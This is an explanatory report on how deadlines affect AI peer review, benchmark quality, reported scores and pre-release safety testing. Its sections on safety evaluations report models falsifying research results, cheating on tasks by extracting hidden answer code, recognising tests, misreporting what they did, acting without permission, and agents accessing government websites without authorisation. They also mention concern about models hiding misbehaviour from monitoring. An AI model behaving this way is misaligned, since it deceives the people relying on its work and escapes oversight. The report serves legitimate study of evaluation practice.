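In 2026, AAAI, another large AI conference, provided an official AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the system produced all the AI reviews in less than 24 hours. In a survey with 5,834 responses, people preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The system sometimes misread equations and tables, and it struggled to tell important problems from minor ones.

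Longer reviews may score higher in surveys like this simply because they are longer. In an earlier randomised experiment described in the NeurIPS slides, researchers padded reviews with useless text, such as a copy of the paper's abstract. Readers gave the padded versions an average of 4.29 out of 7 and the originals 3.73.

### What reviewers can check

A careful reviewer can check in a few hours whether the conclusions match the tables, whether the authors compared their method with the obvious alternatives, and whether they reported more than one training run. The reviewer can't repeat the experiments, which may take days of computing. Rogers and Augenstein argue that reviewers therefore can't provide real quality control, which would require making sure the results are reproducible.

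They describe reviewers using shortcuts, such as judging a paper by its English, its topic or whether it beats the best previous score. They blame these habits mainly on how vague the task is. Reviewers have to rank papers with quite different strengths, and they can't work out whether a new dataset is better than a new theorem by spending more time on the reviews.

Reviewers also miss errors that are visible in the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his team wrote three versions of a paper, each with one major error in a key contribution, and submitted them to a leading AI conference. They received 79 reviews. Makkuni (2025), in *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity*, reports that 54 reviewers made no comment on the flawed part, 19 called it sound and one thought it looked "really fishy". These figures leave out five reviews, but even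 if all five spotted the error, more than nine in ten reviewers missed it.

This helps explain why so many mistakes reach published papers. Makkuni attributes the result largely to time pressure, but the experiment didn't include reviewers with more time. It also used versions of a single paper, so the miss rate could be quite different for other papers.

AI tools can do some of this checking quickly. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) planted errors in ICML 2025 papers and found that GPT-5, the best of five models, located 39% of them when allowed ten guesses per paper. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The study didn't count false alarms, which would take up reviewers' time.

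The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Hurried machine learning papers may have similar gaps, because authors don't have to mention the experiments they skipped.

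## How do release deadlines affect benchmarks and reported scores?

AI companies usually publish benchmark scores when they release a model. A release deadline can therefore lead to a flawed benchmark, if its makers rush to finish it, or an unreliable score, if the company rushes to run or report the test. Flawed benchmarks and unreliable scores are both well documented, but haste has been shown to be a cause in very few cases, and some have better explanations.

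Companies use coding scores to promote new models and to decide which tools to buy, as Ganhotra points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026). The scores can also affect safety, because OpenAI uses benchmark results when it decides whether and how to deploy a model, according to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

### Five minutes to check an answer

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions, in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, and *Nature* published the work a year later, according to the University of Sydney (2026). One question asks how many paired tendons a particular bone supports in a hummingbird.

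*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) says that reviewers didn't have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes, and that a review took three to five minutes. Reading the final 2,500 questions once would take about 208 hours at five minutes each, or more than a year of full-time work for one person at an hour each.

Nobody has shown that the launch date caused this limit. A shortage of experts may have mattered more than a shortage of time, since few people can check a question about hummingbird tendons.

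In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, had experts use AI to help check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It estimated that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of the text-only questions, with a 95% range of about 25% to 33%. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported the finding and noted that the original reviewers had spent little time on their reviews. The estimate doesn't cover the rest of the exam, such as the mathematics questions. A contradicted answer may also be right, because published papers contain mistakes too.

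The test's makers, Phan and colleagues, responded with their own checks. They report that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The figure for those subjects rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's estimate, when they relied on a single expert per question. So part of the dispute is about how many experts have to agree before an answer counts as wrong. Even the lower figures are large for a test on which companies compete over a few points.

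Phan and colleagues had planned to clean up the questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) after release. About a month after the announcement, Scale AI offered a bounty for reports of serious errors. FutureHouse later published a smaller set of questions it had vetted, and Phan and colleagues promised HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating.

The most thorough revision came from a team at Alibaba. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accepted 668 of the questions as written, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. The 73% of questions that were revised or marked uncertain didn't necessarily have wrong answers, because the revisions also dealt with faults in the worked solutions, which don't affect a model's score, and the team couldn't settle the uncertain ones.

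Eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam. On questions where the wording or the answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. If those questions account for the whole rise, they make up roughly a quarter of the exam, which is in line with the other estimates. This check is rough because leaving out uncertain questions could also have changed the average.

### Why wrong answers pass for hard questions

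FutureHouse blamed the errors on the incentives behind the exam. Questions went to human reviewers only if leading AI models had failed to answer them. This filters out easy questions, but it also lets through questions whose official answer is wrong, because a model that answers them correctly seems to have failed.

Suppose a share $e$ of submitted questions have wrong official answers, and models always appear to fail them. Suppose also that models fail a share $f$ of the sound questions. After the filter, the share with wrong answers is

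$$\frac{e}{e+(1-e)f}$$

Suppose a benchmark keeps only the questions that current models fail. If 5% of submitted questions have wrong answer keys, and models fail all of those and 20% of the sound ones, about 21% of the questions kept will have wrong keys. If better models fail only 10% of the sound ones, the share rises to 34%. Any benchmark built this way therefore needs more checking per question than an ordinary exam, and the need grows as models improve.

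More time for reviewers would therefore have helped, even if the filter caused most of the errors.

### Errors that slower checking missed

SWE-bench Verified is a good test of whether careful review is enough. It gives an AI system a real bug report from an open-source project and runs hidden tests on the system's code. To build it in 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 existing problems, and kept 500.

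OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82. Those are about 16% of the full benchmark, and the flawed share could be higher because the other 362 problems weren't audited in the same way. In one problem, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

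The review was hardly rushed, since each problem had three reviewers. Some flaws are hard to see until a capable model writes a correct solution that is still marked as a failure. When models are weak, these false failures are hard to distinguish from the many genuine ones.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, because it seemed to have fewer leaked solutions. But a benchmark with few leaked solutions can still have broken tasks. Later that year OpenAI audited the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, estimated that about 30% were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks out of 731, and a separate review with five engineers per task found 249. It would have been better to audit the tasks fully before recommending them, but OpenAI didn't attribute the mistake to a lack of time.

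In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%. These include 223 tasks whose only specific change was to the files used for grading and 15 with rewording that fixed no defect, so the 66% is not an error rate. A better guide is the 200 tasks that two AI-assisted audits picked out as suspect. Dan and colleagues discarded 89 of these, repaired 68 and left 43 unchanged. The 157 they discarded or repaired make up about 21% of the whole benchmark.

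Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on those 200 tasks, or about two hours per task. That is 24 times the limit for Humanity's Last Exam, though a programming task is different from an exam question. An engineer who had never seen the original task also had to solve each rewritten one from the instructions alone before it could go into the new version.

Faults like these seem to be common. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks, with rates ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment.

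The agent also raises false alarms. On three benchmarks with lists of known faults, between 41% and 58% of its findings clearly matched a listed fault. The lists are incomplete, so some of the other findings were real, but the true share of faulty tasks could be well below 25.7%.

The high figure for safety benchmarks is worrying, even though it counts only suspected faults. About half of them concerned grading. A program can usually grade a mathematics answer by comparing it with the correct number, whereas a safety test may need another AI model to judge whether a reply was harmful. Wang and colleagues attribute the faults to the complexity of modern benchmarks and to experts leaving their assumptions unstated. Many of the benchmarks came from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, so their makers had a conference deadline, but the audit has no comparison group without a deadline.

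### Tired staff and a customised model

The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 is a clear case of haste. Futurism's *Off the Charts* describes a chart in OpenAI's livestream that gave GPT-5's score of 52.8 a taller bar than an older model's higher score. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* reports that graphs about deception also had the wrong labels. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "people were working late and were very tired".

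Altman also wrote on Reddit that staff had botched the bar charts "overnight" and put wrong numbers on another slide, according to Tech.co. He said the numbers on the bar charts were accurate, and OpenAI corrected the charts in its blog post. The haste therefore seems to have affected the slides rather than the tests.

This explanation is believable, though it comes from the company that made the mistake. The misdrawn bar made the new model look better, so it could also have been marketing, but a deliberate trick would probably have been less obvious, since anyone watching could see that the bars didn't match the numbers. If a tired employee had instead run a rival model with the wrong settings, the chart would have shown no sign of the error.

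Haste is a poor explanation for the dispute over Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025. Willison (2025) quotes Meta's announcement, which reported a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version". On LMArena, people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. A model's score depends on how often it wins and against which opponents.

Meta released a different version from the one it entered on LMArena. In a statement that Willison reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena changed its rules and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder (2025) found that the customised model gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons.

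LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o. *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes one user's post that put the released version in 32nd place.

Customising a model for voters takes extra work, so Meta did not do it to save time, and marketing is the more natural explanation. The announcement mentioned an experimental version, but a reader could easily have assumed that the downloadable model would do about as well. A rule that companies must enter the model they release would have fixed this, but a later release date would not.

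### What one quick run hides

A score without a margin of error can mislead even if the questions are sound and the chart is correct. Suppose a model answers 70% of 200 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample of all the questions that the benchmark's makers could have asked, the standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ questions is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{200}}\approx 0.032$$

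With a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points, the 95% range for a score of 70% is roughly 63.6% to 76.4%. Halving the width of that range requires four times as many questions.

| Questions | 95% margin for one score of 70% | 95% margin for the gap between two such scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±12.7 points | ±18.0 points |
| 200 | ±6.4 points | ±9.0 points |
| 500 | ±4.0 points | ±5.7 points |
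| 2,500 | ±1.8 points | ±2.5 points |

The last column assumes that each model answered a different set of questions. Models usually answer the same ones, which makes comparisons more precise. Suppose one model scores 75% and another 70% on the same 200 questions. If the better model alone gets 15 questions right and the other alone gets five right, the 5-point gap has a margin of error of about 4.3 points, so it is probably real. If those counts are 30 and 20, the gap is the same but the margin is 6.9 points, and chance could explain it. A reader who sees only the two totals can't tell which case applies. Publishing the result for each question would let readers check, and would take almost no extra time.

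Repeated runs measure a different kind of chance variation, since a model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Suppose our model always gets 120 of the 200 questions right, always gets 40 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 40. Its average score is 70%, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points between runs. A company that ran the test five times and published the best result would gain about 1.8 points on average, just as researchers can raise their scores by reporting only their best random seed.

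Averaging ten runs reduces the overall standard error only from 3.2 points to 2.9, because most of the uncertainty comes from having just 200 questions. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) similarly found that variation between runs of a reasoning test mattered less than having only 37 questions or only five people in the comparison group. The best estimate placed GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance, but the 95% range went down to the 86th.

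There seems to be no recent count of how many system cards or benchmark papers report the statistical uncertainty in their scores. Practice varies even within a single paper. Dan and colleagues give 95% ranges for scores on their full set of 642 tasks, but not in the column for a harder set of 51. On the harder set, Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 58.8% and a model called Inkling scores 56.9%, a difference of one task. Each score has a margin of error of more than 13 percentage points.

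OpenAI's article on SWE-bench Verified reports that the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but gives no margin of error. If the models had answered separate sets of 500 questions, the margin of error for the difference would be about 5.1 points, slightly less than the 6-point gain. The real margin is probably smaller because they answered the same 500 questions, but the total scores aren't enough to calculate it.

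None of these margins accounts for faulty questions. If 18% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, and models never match them by luck, a perfect model will score 82% on every run. Ganhotra proposes that leaderboards also report a score on a cleaned subset of the questions, which would at least make such errors visible.

### Checks that take longer than the test

Extra runs are the easiest check to fit into a short schedule, because a company with enough computers can do them all at once. Other checks need people to make decisions or read what the model wrote.

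It is hard to test rival models under equal settings. Dan and colleagues ran OpenAI's models in Codex, most of Anthropic's in Claude Code, and the other models in a program called mini-swe-agent, with reasoning settings from "high" to "max". The table shows these differences, but a gap between two entries could still come from the software or the setting as well as the model. Time limits can also affect scores, since an agent may fail a task only because it ran out of time. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) therefore counts timeouts separately for each program used to run the models.

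Scores also need to come from the same version of a benchmark to be comparable. An audit described in *Benchmarks as Software* found defects in 28 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work. The maintainers released the repairs as version 2.1. A company that compares its new score on 2.1 with a rival's old score on 2.0 may mistake the effect of the repairs for progress. Wang and colleagues found that leaving out faulty tasks raised average performance on version 2 by 9.6%.

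Searching for leaked benchmark questions takes planning. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. The company then used GPT-5 to question three other models about every problem in the benchmark, over 15 turns, while another model rated how much their answers revealed. Staff read the strongest cases themselves. Every model tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, so each had probably been trained on part of the benchmark.

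Reading failed answers shows whether the model or the task caused the failure. Dan and colleagues ran four combinations of model and software on every task and had an AI judge examine the failures. They found 54 suspect tasks, including 39 that an earlier audit of the instructions and tests had missed. Successful answers also need reading because a model in the same project copied published solutions for 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved only 237 of them without access to GitHub. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding similar copying.

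AI tools have sped up much of the work of checking benchmarks. OpenAI says models can now inspect tests and answers at a depth that was previously too expensive. The timing of each check still matters. A company can audit a benchmark's questions months before it has a model to test, so a release date is a weak excuse for using a benchmark with known faults. But it can't read a new model's answers until the model exists, and if it changes the model in the last week, it has to run the test and read the answers again.

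## How long do safety evaluators get before a model is released?

Since late 2024, outside evaluators have usually had between three days and four weeks to test a new model, judging by the cases where the length was published. The length has shown no steady trend since then, though some earlier models had months of testing. For many evaluations, no length has been published.

A few organisations appear repeatedly in these records. METR measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage, and SecureBio studies biological risks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test models.

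### Published testing times

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, is the fullest list and draws mainly on system cards and METR's reports. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so some entries may be wrong. The details for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model and release date | Outside tester | Length of access or testing | Version tested and other details |
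|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Not stated | OpenAI began recruiting them in August 2022 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | A February 2024 version |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Red-teamers | About 2.5 months before release | Versions from several stages of training |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Testing ended three days before release |
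| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | The week covers most of the work, not all |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | An earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks | OpenAI and METR give different figures |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks | About three weeks of evaluation work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days at most | An early snapshot, at "fairly short notice" |
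| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Some checks used an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Testing began 11 days before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | US CAISI | 1 week | Included at least two to three days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US CAISI | 1 week | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo | Not stated | First checkpoint arrived 12 days before release; no formal assessment |
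| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days | Near-final version; visible reasoning for two days |

The table leaves out several newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Mythos 5.2, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4. It also leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR describes its access to that model in detail but doesn't say how many days it lasted.

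The measured length of an evaluation depends on which end date is used. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before it shared preliminary results on 1 August and four weeks before the release on 7 August. The three-week figure is more useful for judging whether the findings could have affected the release, since a result that arrives on launch day is probably too late.

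For some models, no one has described a period of outside testing before release. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists 13 evaluations through November 2025, ten of them done in partnership with the developer. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models and had no company involvement, so METR presumably couldn't start until the models were public.

### The GPT-4o launch and the o3 report

Two press accounts describe OpenAI's safety staff running short of time. The first, Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, reports that the safety team had little time to test GPT-4o before its May 2024 release, and that the company sent out invitations to a launch party before the team had run its tests. "We basically failed at the process," an unnamed source said.

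This could be true even though the table shows red-teamers using GPT-4o for about ten weeks before its launch. The red-teamers were outsiders working with unfinished versions, and they continued until late June, about six weeks after the public release. The safety team could still have been rushed in its own tests.

The second account is a *Financial Times* report from April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released o3. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had only days to evaluate o3, whereas GPT-4 was tested for six months. People involved said testing had become less thorough and that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One of them called the hurry "reckless". Windows Central adds that some testers might have had less than a week.

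METR had at least 15 days to evaluate o3, so not everyone had so little time. The sources were also anonymous, and unhappy staff are more likely to talk to a newspaper. Still, several people with firsthand knowledge of the work described the same change.

Some of their complaints were about the methods as well as the schedule. OpenAI had promised to test for misuse with customised versions of its models, for example by training a model further on biology to see how dangerous it could become. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of the version the public would get. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models.

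OpenAI said it needed fewer days for testing because it had automated some of the tests. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Windows Central reports this response alongside both accounts, although OpenAI gave it in response to the 2025 report.

The time evaluators get is reasonable for tests that a computer can run and score. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming of GPT-6 Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, a widely used AI processor. No team of people could do that much testing in a week, but about 1,200 of these processors could.

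Automation helps much less when testers have to design a new experiment. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop. Outside testers may also lack the computers they need. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that few organisations outside the major AI developers have the infrastructure and expertise for OpenAI's largest tests.

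OpenAI could support its claim by testing one model with both the old process and the new one and comparing the results. Neither article mentions such a comparison, so OpenAI's answer explains how testing could have become faster but doesn't show that it stayed as good.

### David Robinson's resignation

The complaint about pace came up again in October 2026, this time from a named source. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

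Robinson blamed a lack of time, but only as part of a wider problem. He told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). He also objected to the company's habit of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards, an approach he said "guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*). A longer evaluation window would reduce the time pressure without changing that approach.

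Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, so 12 launches average one every three and a half months. If the company had tested each of those models for six months, as it reportedly did with GPT-4, the tests would have overlapped.

His account is worth taking seriously because he saw the launches up close, but it is one person's view of one company. The reports themselves offer only weak evidence about haste. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a set of health questions 19 days after release, because it had run the test with the wrong configuration. With more time to check, OpenAI might have caught the error, but it didn't give haste as the reason.

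### Is testing time shrinking?

The most striking drop, from six months for GPT-4 to a few days for o3, isn't a fair comparison, because the six months cover OpenAI's whole testing effort and the few days are what some individual testers had. Comparing the table's early entries with its later ones has the same problem, since the early ones describe groups of red-teamers and most of the later ones describe a single organisation.

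Following one tester over time gives a fairer comparison. METR's testing windows for OpenAI's models grew from six days for o1-preview to three or four weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI had up to seven days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. UK AISI's three windows are weak evidence of a decline, because the shortest would come last one time in three if their order were random.

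Short testing windows are common, though they aren't getting steadily shorter. In ten of the table's 13 evaluations since September 2024 with a stated length, the tester had eight days or less. Only GPT-5 had a window close to the 20 working days that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most serious risks.

Evaluations with published lengths may not be typical. Testers who felt rushed have a reason to mention it, and developers that allowed plenty of time have a reason to advertise it, so it is hard to guess whether the other evaluations were longer or shorter.

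Frequent releases make long evaluations difficult. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 eight weeks after Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a four-week evaluation would have taken half that time. But models released close together may differ less, which leaves less to test each time.

The total amount of outside testing could also be growing even if each tester gets only a few days. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. At least five outside organisations tested GPT-6 Astra. The total hours outside testers spend on a model would be a better guide to whether testing is shrinking than the days each one gets, but nobody seems to publish that figure.

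OpenAI probably spent longer testing GPT-4 than it did some later models, and evaluators at both OpenAI and Anthropic have often had about a week. The remaining evidence consists of scattered cases that don't support a broader conclusion.

### What a number of days leaves out

CAISI had Claude Opus 4.5 for a week, which included at least two or three days of red-teaming. Apollo had GPT-6 Astra for three days but could read the model's reasoning on only two of them.

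Evaluators can still collect a lot of data in a short time. In one test, Apollo gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task to see whether the model would falsify the results. The model did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. Apollo did another 20,000 runs with a prompt explaining the harm that false data would do, and found no falsified labels. If Apollo completed all 30,000 runs within its three days, it averaged about seven a minute.

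With that many runs, chance explains very little of the result. The 95% range for the falsification rate is roughly 0.10% to 0.27%. Yet Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found weren't substantial evidence about the model either way, because it had limited time to test and the model often recognised that it was probably being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, appeared in the model's reasoning in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Another 10,000 runs of the same test would narrow the range but wouldn't reduce evaluation awareness.

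#### Depth of access

Testers who can see more of a model can learn more in the same time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a second version without safeguards, and the model's unedited reasoning. UK AISI received summaries of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, but up to 80% of them were missing in long simulated cyberattacks.

More testing time can't settle some questions, such as how to count attempts in which a model cheats. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on its tasks, for instance by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. METR's main measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

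METR also worried that later models might learn to hide misbehaviour from the company's monitoring rather than stop misbehaving. It thinks testers can't check for this in an ordinary pre-release evaluation, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

Testers may have to take the developer's word for things they can't check themselves. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's assurances that training hadn't taught the model to hide its reasoning and that the company had shared any technique known to greatly improve performance. METR said it hadn't verified these claims, and an extra week with the same access would have done little to change that.

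Even a long evaluation is of little use to the public if a contract stops the tester from publishing the result. Outside testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews their reports before publication. METR writes that this review didn't change the conclusions of its GPT-5.6 Sol report, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that depended on non-public information.

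#### Which version the testers had

The difference between a checkpoint and the released model mattered for GPT-5.5. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests, in six hours of expert red-teaming. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), UK AISI couldn't properly test the final safeguards. A few hours with the finished version might have been more useful than several extra days with an earlier one.

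Developers can't easily offer testers both a long testing window and access to the final model. If a company finishes a model ten days before release, nobody can test the finished version for longer than that before it comes out. Testers who want a month have to start with a checkpoint and then repeat the most important tests on the final model. OpenAI says its checkpoints are nearly identical to the final models, which would make this less of a problem, but even small changes to safeguards can matter a great deal in tests of whether they hold.

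#### What the testers already knew

Evaluators can learn more from a short evaluation if they have already tested an earlier model. METR had already examined GPT-5 when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so it mainly needed to find out whether the new model was more than a small step forward. It estimated that the model could handle tasks of about 2 hours 42 minutes, up from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, and judged the improvement to be in line with the trend. Having two weeks to answer that question isn't obviously worse than having four weeks to evaluate GPT-5.

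The four private companies that tried to break GPT-6 Astra's safeguards had a similar advantage, because they knew OpenAI's policies and systems from working on earlier launches. They found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. But familiarity helps less when a model can do something new. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability, so testers couldn't assume it would behave like its predecessors.

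#### How many people took part

Published testing periods rarely come with staff numbers. Microsoft's red team is an exception. More than 70 experts tested GPT-5 over several weeks, which could easily be more work than a small group does in two months. But Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, as miclchen points out, so its team isn't independent in the way that METR is.

Outside experts sometimes review a company's tests instead of running their own. When OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and modify, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible and asked outside groups to review the method and results. The review took several weeks and led OpenAI to change how it ran the tests. A reviewer who finds a flaw in a company's main experiment may do more good than one who spends the same weeks running a smaller test, but a table of access times can't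 show that difference.

### When the release date moves

Test results can also change the deadline, as they did when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont described the launch as delayed, but *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal*) reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release altogether and would work on making later models safer.

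Compared with its predecessor, the model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue a task without asking permission. Zeff called the decision a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

The case shows that a company can act on bad results even when the launch is only days or weeks away. The length of the internal tests isn't public, so the case can't be used to judge how much testing time is enough. OpenAI also had unusual reasons to be careful. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation.

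Researchers quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the halt. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it odd to debate it, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell cars whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford objected that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process.

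Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem. A delay is therefore most useful if it gives testers time to build new tests as well as repeat the old ones.

A later release date doesn't guarantee more time for every tester. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing after deciding that the model's hacking abilities might reach the critical level, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Apollo still had only three days with the model. UK AISI reported that limited time made its work on whether people could monitor the model's reasoning less thorough, and it didn't complete the tests in which the model works as an agent.

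## How much do safety test results depend on the time spent?

A model's measured ability can rise sharply when testers spend more time or computing power on the evaluation, but on some tests scores barely change. When METR first tested OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, it scored well below the older GPT-4o. METR runs each model with agent software, which lets the model run commands, see the results and choose its next step. After about four days of work on that software, o1-preview matched the best public model.

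Later data fit this account. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. In METR's June 2025 figures, o1-preview had a time horizon of 22 minutes, compared with 18 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and nine for GPT-4o. The margins of error are wide, so o1-preview may not have been better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But if METR had stopped before adapting the software, it would have placed o1-preview in the wrong part of the ranking.

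The improvement may have been unusually large because OpenAI had trained o1-preview to reason at length before answering, and software written for older models may have worked poorly with it.

METR warned of a similar problem with o3 in April 2025. It had tested the model "in a relatively short time" with simple agent software, and expected more elicitation to produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR estimated o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half, according to OpenAI's system card for the model. That figure is best read as a minimum, but we can't tell from the warning how much higher the true figure was.

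Elicitation can be short even without a release deadline. METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen models that were already public, and spent roughly one workday on each, less than it had spent on some earlier models. It concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as the leading models of late 2024. Some of that apparent lag could reflect the lighter effort.

### Why short tests usually underestimate ability

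Suppose testers try $k$ methods of elicitation, which succeed at rates $s_1$ to $s_k$, and report the best. Their result is

$$M_k = \max(s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_k) \le A$$

where $A$ is the success rate of the best method anyone could find. Trying another method can raise $M_k$ or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. Testers with less time try fewer methods, so their errors mostly run towards underestimating the model.

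This reasoning depends on accurate success rates. If testers try many methods a few times each, the best result will be partly due to luck, just as researchers inflate a score by reporting their best training run. METR gave an extreme example in its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It imagined a composite agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. The composite had a time horizon of about ten hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR noted that choosing the best agents after seeing the results biased the ten-hour figure upwards.

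Checking can also introduce bias. METR read many of the failed attempts by an earlier checkpoint and found seven tasks with problems, such as unclear instructions. Excluding these tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. Because METR examined only failures, it could find tasks that were unfairly hard but not tasks that were unfairly easy.

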